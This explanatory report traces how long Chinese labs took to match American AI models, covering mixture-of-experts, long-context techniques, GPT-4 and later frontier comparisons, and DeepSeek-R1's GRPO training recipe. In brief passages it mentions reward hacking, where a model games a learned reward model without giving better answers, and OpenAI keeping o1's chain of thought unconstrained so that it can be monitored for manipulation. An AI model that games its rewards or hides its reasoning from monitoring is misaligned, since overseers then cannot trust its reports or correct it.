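| Switch Transformer, January 2021 | Under 5 | 40 |
| GLaM, December 2021 | Already reached | 29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Already reached | 5 |

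Mixtral, the last starting point, was a model from the French company Mistral that anyone could download. It performed about as well as a dense model that needed several times as much compute to run. The five-month figure is a misleading measure of how quickly DeepSeek reacted, because the DeepSeekMoE paper appeared only 34 days after Mixtral, too soon to be a response. GLaM is a better starting point for the competitive criterion, since it was the first public evidence that a mixture-of-experts model could beat GPT-3 at the kind of task GPT-3 was built for.

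Even the 29-month gap after GLaM was mostly due to neglect, and American labs neglected the method too. OpenAI reportedly used it in GPT-4, but Meta, which had published research on it in 2021, kept its Llama models dense until April 2025, 11 months after DeepSeek-V2. A dense model is easier to train reliably, and a mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its experts even though each token uses only a few. A lab could reasonably ignore the method until someone showed in a first-rate model that the savings in computation outweighed these drawbacks.

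Google and DeepMind were in a similar position before GPT-3. According to Cottier, they already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, and only needed to be convinced that scaling one up would be so useful. Publication makes a method available, but a lab also needs a reason to spend millions of dollars on it. A long lag after a paper can therefore mean that other labs saw no such reason. This confounds any comparison with products whose methods were withheld, because a product demonstrates its own value.

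### Long context

Long context only partly fits the published group. American labs launched the first products without fully explaining how they worked, while other researchers, some of them Chinese, published ways to get a similar result.

A Transformer compares each token with the others, and needs to know how far apart they are. Rotary position encoding, the most common way of telling it, is itself Chinese. Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published it in April 2021. The method splits the vector for each token into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For the token at position *m*, it rotates pair *i* by the angle

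$$m\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$$

where *d* is the length of the vector and *i* counts from zero. When the model compares tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the result depends on the difference between their rotations, (*m* − *n*)*θᵢ*, and so on the distance between the tokens. The first pairs turn quickly and separate near neighbours, while the last ones turn very slowly and register long distances. EleutherAI used the method in its GPT-J model two months later, and Google and Meta subsequently adopted it. In this case Chinese researchers were the originators and Western labs followed.

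A model trained on short texts fails on long ones because long texts produce rotations that did not occur in its training. In June 2023, researchers at Meta published a simple remedy called position interpolation. It multiplies each position by *L*/*L′*, where *L* is the maximum length in the original training and *L′* is the new maximum, both in tokens. When a model is extended from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, for example, position 32,000 becomes position 2,000. All the rotations then fall within the range covered in training, and the model needs only brief further training, up to 1,000 steps in Meta's experiments.

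But interpolation squeezes neighbouring tokens together, which blurs the fast-turning pairs. YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published in August 2023, leaves those pairs alone, fully interpolates the slow ones and partly interpolates those in between. It also rescales the scores the model uses to compare tokens, to make up for attention being spread over more tokens. In September, Meta published another method, which raises the formula's base above 10,000 so that the slower pairs turn even more slowly.

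Ring Attention, which Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel at Berkeley published in October 2023, addresses the remaining problem of memory by spreading a long input over many chips arranged in a ring. Each chip keeps one block of the text and compares it with the other blocks as they pass around the ring, until it has made all the comparisons it needs. The transfers happen during the calculation, so they add little time. The result is exact, and the maximum input length grows in proportion to the number of chips.

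Chinese developers adopted the simpler methods quickly. Alibaba's first Qwen model, released in August 2023, used a variation on interpolation that a future co-author of YaRN had posted on Reddit around the end of June. In early November 2023, less than six weeks after Meta's paper on changing the base, the startup 01.AI released Yi-34B-200K, which used that method to handle inputs of 200,000 tokens. 01.AI later reported that the extension had required only 100 further training steps on long texts. YaRN took about eight months to appear in a leading Chinese model, when DeepSeek used it to extend DeepSeek-V2 to 128,000 tokens. The Shanghai company MiniMax used a version of Ring Attention in the training system for MiniMax-01, 15 months after the Berkeley paper. These times are upper limits, since labs may have used the methods earlier without disclosing it.

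The lags look different when counted from the release of the American products. Anthropic extended Claude's context to 100,000 tokens on 11 May 2023, before Meta had published position interpolation. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context of up to a million tokens, on 15 February 2024. Google disclosed that the model was a mixture-of-experts, but not how it had achieved the longer context.

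| American product | Chinese model | Days later | What the Chinese model matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 100,000 tokens | Kimi Chat, October 2023 | 151 | Length, approximately |
| Claude, 100,000 tokens | Yi-34B-200K, November 2023 | About 180 | Length, with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens | Kimi's trial version, March 2024 | 32 | Length, by the company's account |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens | GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, June 2024 | 111 | Length, with open weights |
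| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 334 | Length and a long-context test score |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens | Qwen2.5-1M, January 2025 | 346 | Length, with open weights and a detailed report |

Moonshot gave Kimi's limits in Chinese characters, 200,000 at launch and two million in the March trial. At one and a half to two characters per token, that is roughly 100,000 to 130,000 tokens at launch and 1 to 1.3 million in the trial. Moonshot published little about how Kimi worked, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on the papers. Its founder, Zhilin Yang, had already worked on handling longer texts, as a co-author of the well-known 2019 paper Transformer-XL.

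A model that accepts a million tokens may find a single sentence hidden in a long document but fail when it has to combine facts from several places. GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M also had only nine billion parameters and was weaker than Gemini in general ability. For a million tokens, the stricter date is therefore January 2025, when MiniMax reported a higher score than Gemini 1.5 Pro's at that length on RULER, a benchmark that includes tasks that require combining facts. That lag of 11 months is about twice the lag behind Claude's 100,000 tokens, though the Claude comparison is based only on length.

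Alibaba trained its January 2025 model, Qwen2.5-1M, on sequences of up to about 262,000 tokens. It then extended that length fourfold with YaRN's rescaling and Dual Chunk Attention, a published method that splits a long text so that the model never has to handle distances between tokens longer than those it was trained on. In its own January 2025 model, MiniMax replaced most of the attention layers with a kind whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to its square. Neither model reproduced a known Google recipe, and Google has not disclosed whether Gemini 1.5 used anything similar.

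## How long did it take to match GPT-4 and later closed models?

A Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google and Anthropic, which had much better access to chips, also needed about a year. American rivals matched later closed models within a few months, while Chinese labs typically took eight months or more. OpenAI withheld its methods from competitors in both countries, so secrecy alone doesn't explain well why Chinese labs took longer.

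### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI gave its reasons, competition and safety, in one sentence of the GPT-4 report, without indicating how much each counted. It also promised further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The report did give competitors some useful information. Before training finished, OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula

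$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. OpenAI fitted the constants to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. It did not print the constants, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could not work out the size of the run. But they learned that small experiments could forecast the result of a very large one, which made spending heavily on such a run less of a gamble.

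OpenAI also reported that tuning on human feedback had little effect on exam results, with the model doing equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. That improvement therefore came mainly from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A competitor could conclude from this that it needed a bigger or better pre-training run, but could not learn how to build one.

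Unconfirmed accounts that began circulating in the summer of 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 repeats that size as fact, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. Even if the accounts were right, they described a design that Google had already published, and a lab trying to match GPT-4 would still have needed the data and training settings.

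### Claims of parity and independent scores

On 17 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed that Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-4 on 16 January 2024 and described it as close to GPT-4 overall. Zhipu's own results support that description but fall short of parity. GLM-4 scored 81.5% on MMLU, against 86.4% in OpenAI's report, and 87.6% against 92% on a set of school mathematics problems. It scored higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, by 72% to 67%.

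Chinese models from that winter look weaker in independent scores. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, 01.AI's Yi-34B, from November 2023, has an ECI of 117.3, about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than eight points below GPT-4's 125.8. This does not refute Baidu's claim, because Yi-34B was fairly small and Ernie 4.0 was presumably much larger. A closed model could also have passed GPT-4 before May 2024 but been tested by too few outsiders for Epoch AI to score it.

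The May 2024 date is plausible, because Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came out on 7 June with a score of 125.3, half a point below GPT-4. But the date is imprecise, because Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a range of 118.6 to 130.4, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scores four points lower than the original. The lag is therefore seven months according to Baidu and 14 months according to the index, though the second figure could be wrong by several months.

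### How long American rivals took

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, was almost seven points behind GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by less than a point on 4 March 2024, 356 days after GPT-4's release. Google had claimed to beat GPT-4 in December 2023, when it reported 90% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, but it had used a more elaborate prompting method. With the five worked examples that OpenAI had used, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

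Google's next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, has an ECI of 132.3, well above GPT-4. Google announced it in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4, but the score combines versions from May and September. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gained almost eight points between those two months, so the early Pro may have been much closer to GPT-4 than that score. If we measure the lag to the May version, Google took 14 months, the same as the first Chinese lab. Meta took 16 months, matching GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

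Most of the wait for GPT-4 was therefore not specific to China. The amount of compute required could explain it as well as secrecy could. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many as for GPT-3. A competitor that knew exactly how GPT-4 was trained would still have had to assemble the chips and complete the run. By the same estimates, Meta used more compute than OpenAI had, while Alibaba came within half a point using about a seventh as much. By mid-2024, a follower could either match GPT-4's scale or train more efficiently. The delay before then doesn't show whether a follower had lacked chips or knowledge.

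### o3 and GPT-5

American competitors matched OpenAI's o3 far more quickly than Chinese labs did. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3's release, and it scores slightly higher than o3 in the December table. Google had come within a point of o3 a month earlier. The first Chinese model to match o3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, came 286 days after o3's release. Both lags are 117 days longer if counted from OpenAI's announcement of o3, as in the table below.

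GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it after 103 days, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched it six days later. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, to be similar to GPT-5, which puts the Chinese lag at about eight months.

| Model to match | Months until another American lab matched it | Months until a Chinese lab matched it | Extra months for China |
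|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 (Claude 3 Opus) | 14 | 2 |
| o3 | 6.6 (Grok 4) | 13.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | About 8 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 5 |

The GPT-5 row mixes two indices, since the American lag comes from Epoch AI's scores and the Chinese lag from CAISI's tests. Even so, the extra time Chinese labs needed compared with American followers was clearly longer for o3 and GPT-5 than for GPT-4. Not publishing a method should slow American and Chinese followers similarly, except that American labs can more easily hire each other's staff. The extra time is therefore better evidence of a disadvantage specific to Chinese labs, such as limited compute, than of the value of secrecy. Secrecy might still explain part of the time American labs needed to catch up, but they needed only about three months for GPT-5.

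### Did the gap widen in 2026?

DeepSeek's own figures implied a much shorter lag for V4 Pro. By those figures, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their questions.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
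| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro was competitive in mathematics and science but well behind on the puzzles, the private programming test and cybersecurity. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

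The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interprets CAISI's chart as evidence of a widening gap, although CAISI's text says only that the gap is about eight months. The article contrasts the chart with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed fairly constant, and suggests that CAISI, a US government body, probably has a political agenda. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it is unlikely to have picked them in response to the results, but it still decided which skills to measure.

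Other measures suggested that the gap was shrinking. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the estimate was 3%. But a percentage gap on a test tends to shrink as the leading models approach full marks, and Inc. Russia reported that only three Chinese models were in LiveBench's top 15.

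The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag in months, but only for cybersecurity. It found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

These results are partly compatible. If the leading models improve faster than before, a follower that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in points. CAISI's figure is also for DeepSeek's April model, and stronger Chinese models came out that summer. The evidence up to the summer doesn't establish that the gap in time widened, and in cybersecurity it suggests the gap narrowed.

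### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, came closer to the American frontier than any earlier Chinese model, at least in everyday use. Arena, which ranks models by testers' preferences, placed it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less.

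The title of the Axios article was exaggerated. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on scaling01's estimate of its ECI, and it was weaker in cybersecurity than in web design. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

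K3 also fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In July, scaling01 had argued that K3 looked so close partly because American labs were holding back finished models while the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, which fits that account but doesn't prove that the model was ready in July. If scaling01 is right, comparisons of public models in July understated the American lead.

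### Models with restricted access

OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4 but sold access to the model to anyone. Anthropic withheld its methods for Claude Mythos Preview and also restricted access, launching it on 7 April 2026 for selected partners because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Withholding a method makes it harder for another lab to build a similar model, while restricting access mainly keeps the model's abilities away from people who might misuse them.

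Anthropic's November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must pass a verification programme to use it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both at the same price. The restriction therefore concerns what customers may do with the model, and Anthropic doesn't have to disclose more of its method for one version than for the other.

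Restricting access can still slow followers, because they can't study the model's answers or train on them. It also makes it harder to confirm that they have matched the model. Mythos Preview has no public ECI, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate one of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. But followers still know that such capabilities are possible, because Anthropic published results showing what the model could do.

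Mythos Preview is a poor test of how much restricted access adds to the lag. Anthropic made Fable 5 (ECI about 160) generally available on 9 June, only 63 days after Mythos Preview. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports that emergency US export controls then took Anthropic's most advanced systems offline in mid-June for all users outside America, so Chinese labs had little time to use Fable 5 openly before the second restriction.

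### Chinese equivalents of Mythos and Astra

Claims that China had matched Mythos appeared before the end of June. ChinaTechNews reported that one Chinese company had announced a cybersecurity model it considered as powerful as Mythos. *Szybko poszło. Chiny ponoć już mają AI porównywalną w niektórych scenariuszach* (2026), in the Polish magazine PC Format, reported a narrower claim by researchers. They found that GLM-5.2, with suitable prompting, performed comparably to Mythos on selected vulnerability-finding tasks, though it remained behind the newest American models in general use. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag by this loosest criterion was 70 days.

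GLM-5.2 then did worse than K3 in the UK AISI and CAISI tests, and K3 was well below the leading American models. Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills, so the Polish report could still be right about the tasks it covers, but it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos overall.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If that gap is measured from GLM-5.3's release, those closed models date from January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. This six-to-seven-month estimate appears to be the one that Tom's Hardware presented in November as a general gap in intelligence.

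scaling01's projections put a full match later still. If Moonshot and Z.ai each continue to improve at their own recent rate, both reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in late December 2026, nearly nine months after its launch and about two months sooner than the trend for China's best models as a group implies. Without a confirmed match by mid-November 2026, the lag should count as "more than seven months".

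GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is too recent to give a useful lag. The strongest candidate for a Chinese equivalent is DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which Bloomberg Intelligence considered comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI based on its LiveBench score. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a South Korean article on the autumn's Chinese releases, shows how much the comparison depends on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both models could search and run code, V4.1 Flash led slightly, 63.9 to 63.6.

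Opus 5 is also older than Astra, so matching it in one setting is not the same as matching Astra. In November, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models above Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max that month but published no benchmark scores with it, so outsiders have little basis for comparing it with Astra.

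## How long did it take to match o1 without its training recipe?

DeepSeek released its first reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview. Google, the first large American company to follow, took 98 days. Two months after its first reasoning model, DeepSeek released R1, which equalled the full o1 in mathematics. OpenAI had withheld almost all of its training method, yet in this case secrecy did little to slow Chinese labs. But much of what they needed was already public, and R1 was weaker than o1 in several other areas.

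### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, a post that describes the method in a few sentences. OpenAI trained the model's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one failed.

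The most useful information for competitors was in two charts, which showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, rose steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and for each answer. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required several times more compute than the last. OpenAI put no numbers on those axes, and outsiders couldn't tell how large the training run had been.

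OpenAI also published o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems and reported how much o1 gained from repeated attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

OpenAI did not disclose the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the rewards, the training questions or the amount of compute. It is also unclear whether the rewards covered the content of the reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, but also that it could not train compliance with its policies into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that chain for signs of manipulation. In October, three of o1's developers described its reasoning in similarly general terms in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a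 forum talk with the same title as the post.

Ordinary users saw only a model-written summary of o1's raw chains of thought. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers paid for hidden reasoning tokens they couldn't read. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the raw chains of thought were user experience, competitive advantage and keeping monitoring possible.

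By the standard applied to GPT-4, o1 is a borderline case of partial method disclosure. OpenAI gave no settings, data or training steps, but it named a technique that few labs were then using at scale, which left other labs with fewer approaches to try.

### What was already public

Google researchers had shown in early 2022 that language models solve more multi-step problems when prompted to write out the intermediate steps. That March, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a training loop based on this idea. The model writes a chain of thought for each question, the developers keep the chains that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. People only have to write a few examples at the start.

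OpenAI itself published "Let's Verify Step by Step" in May 2023. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a model to predict whether a step was correct. When this model chose among many attempted solutions, it picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems. The researchers also released the labels. They used the scoring model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

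In August 2024, five weeks before o1-preview, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of test-time compute, the computation a model spends on answering. A small model with more test-time compute could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. Extra compute helped much less on the hardest problems.

DeepSeek had also published the algorithm it would later use for R1. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* that February and used it to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This was a long way from o1. The model's answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and a learned reward model scored them. R1 would write up to 32 times as much, and simple rules would score its reasoning.

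DeepSeek therefore had a suitable algorithm, and people who knew how to use it, seven months before o1-preview. But nobody had yet shown publicly that far more reinforcement learning, with far longer chains of thought, would produce such a large improvement. In comments collected in Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting" because it led other labs to form teams dedicated to replication.

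### The first followers

DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its website without releasing its weights or a paper. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later but explained little about its training. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the day DeepSeek released R1, and both companies published technical reports.

The scores below are the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. They come from each model's own developer, except for the lower of QwQ's two science scores, which DeepSeek measured. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and GPQA Diamond is the graduate-level science test.

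| Model | Developer | Date | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Late November 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 or 65.2 |
| o1, December version | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 77.5 | 96.2 | Not reported |
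| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Both November models had already passed o1-preview in mathematics, but they were well behind it in science, where even R1 scored slightly lower than o1-preview had in September. The match therefore dates to November if measured by AIME alone, but on GPQA R1 had only come close by January.

Alibaba reported a science score for QwQ almost 11 points higher than the one Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. A difference that large between two tests of the same model is a reason not to read much into small gaps elsewhere in the table.

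Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, a month after R1-Lite-Preview. A second version followed on 21 January, the day after R1. By Google's figures, it scored 73.3% on AIME and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, which put it behind R1 in mathematics and ahead in science. Anthropic and xAI released their first reasoning models in February. Chinese labs took no longer than other American labs to match o1, though they would later take five or six months longer to match o3 and GPT-5.

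The release dates may make American labs look slower than they were. Hendrycks told Second Thoughts that almost every leading lab probably had an o1-level model internally by January 2025. He thought they could reasonably wait to release it, because costs were falling and performance was rising so quickly that another month or two would give them a better product. He offered little direct evidence apart from Google's model, which observers presumed was distilled from a larger one.

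### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning alone to V3-Base, the pre-trained version of its V3 model, to produce an experimental model called R1-Zero. The January 2025 paper explained the main steps, and a later revision added many of the settings and data sizes.

Each training step used 32 questions with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks and multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to verify them automatically. For each question, training went as follows:

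1. The model wrote 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another.
2. A program scored the answers by fixed rules. A correct mathematical result earned 1 and a wrong one 0, while code had to pass a set of tests. A separate reward encouraged the model to use the tags.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group's.
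4. Training adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each answer *i* an advantage, *A*, calculated from its reward *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

*G* is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. (If all four use the tags properly, the format reward raises them equally and doesn't change the advantages.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

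If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets only 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare success has more influence than a routine one. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

In the fourth step, training changes the model to increase this quantity:

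$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

Here *ρ* is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Raising *ρ* for an answer with a positive advantage increases the total, but the clip limits how much one update can gain this way. If *ε* is 0.2, a common choice, making such an answer more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the total further. DeepSeek used a much looser limit for R1, with *ε* at 10, because it found that a tight one stopped the model from learning from many tokens. The last term, *D*, is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave it a very small weight, *β* = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

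The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes its advantages using a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the main one, and its predictions are especially difficult to make for long reasoning, because the main model may later contradict what it wrote earlier. GRPO has no value model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a lab therefore needs to keep only two sets of weights in memory instead of three. However, the main model usually has to write many more answers per question.

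Even so, GRPO was probably not essential. In DeepSeek's own test on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO's results after the researchers tuned one of PPO's settings. A competitor that had never read about GRPO could probably have trained a similar model with an older algorithm and more compute.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. (The January version of the paper gave 71.0% for a single answer.) DeepSeek never showed it an example of good reasoning during this training, so R1-Zero did not need o1's hidden chains of thought as examples. Its answers grew longer without any instruction to lengthen them, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

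DeepSeek describes a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment", when the model learned to reconsider its work. The sharpest increase came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which also produced a jump in accuracy. The higher limit may explain some of the increase in "wait".

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and it was poor at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four further stages:

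1. **Starting examples.** DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model on them.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero method, with an added reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek accepted a small loss of performance in exchange for readable text.
3. **Training on selected answers.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of many questions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained on the whole set.
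4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Rules still scored the reasoning, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek added learned reward models last because a model can learn to score well on them without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. It used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, similarly explains that rules come first to protect the model's reasoning while it is still fragile.

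DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

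R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability and was better than R1 at science. The later training stages mostly made the model usable as an assistant. A competitor that wanted only to reproduce o1's reasoning therefore did not need the full recipe.

### Had R1 caught up with o1?

DeepSeek described R1 as "on par" with o1 in mathematics, and the AIME and MATH-500 scores support that. But DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1's API from mainland China, so they copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The two models' scores therefore come from tests run under different conditions.

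Guo and colleagues give scores for both models on ten benchmarks, and each model leads on five. R1's leads are small, at most 2.5 points. Some of o1's are much larger:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 (December version) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
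| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The SimpleQA gap probably reflects differences in the base models' factual knowledge more than in reasoning, since V3 scored only 24.9 before the reasoning training. The Aider gap is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each answer took too long.

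Another weakness of AIME 2024 as a test is that its problems were public before DeepSeek finished collecting V3's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but it could not rule out paraphrases. On the 2025 exam, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, a gap of less than one problem on a 15-question exam. R1's ability was therefore clearly real, though perhaps slightly below o1's.

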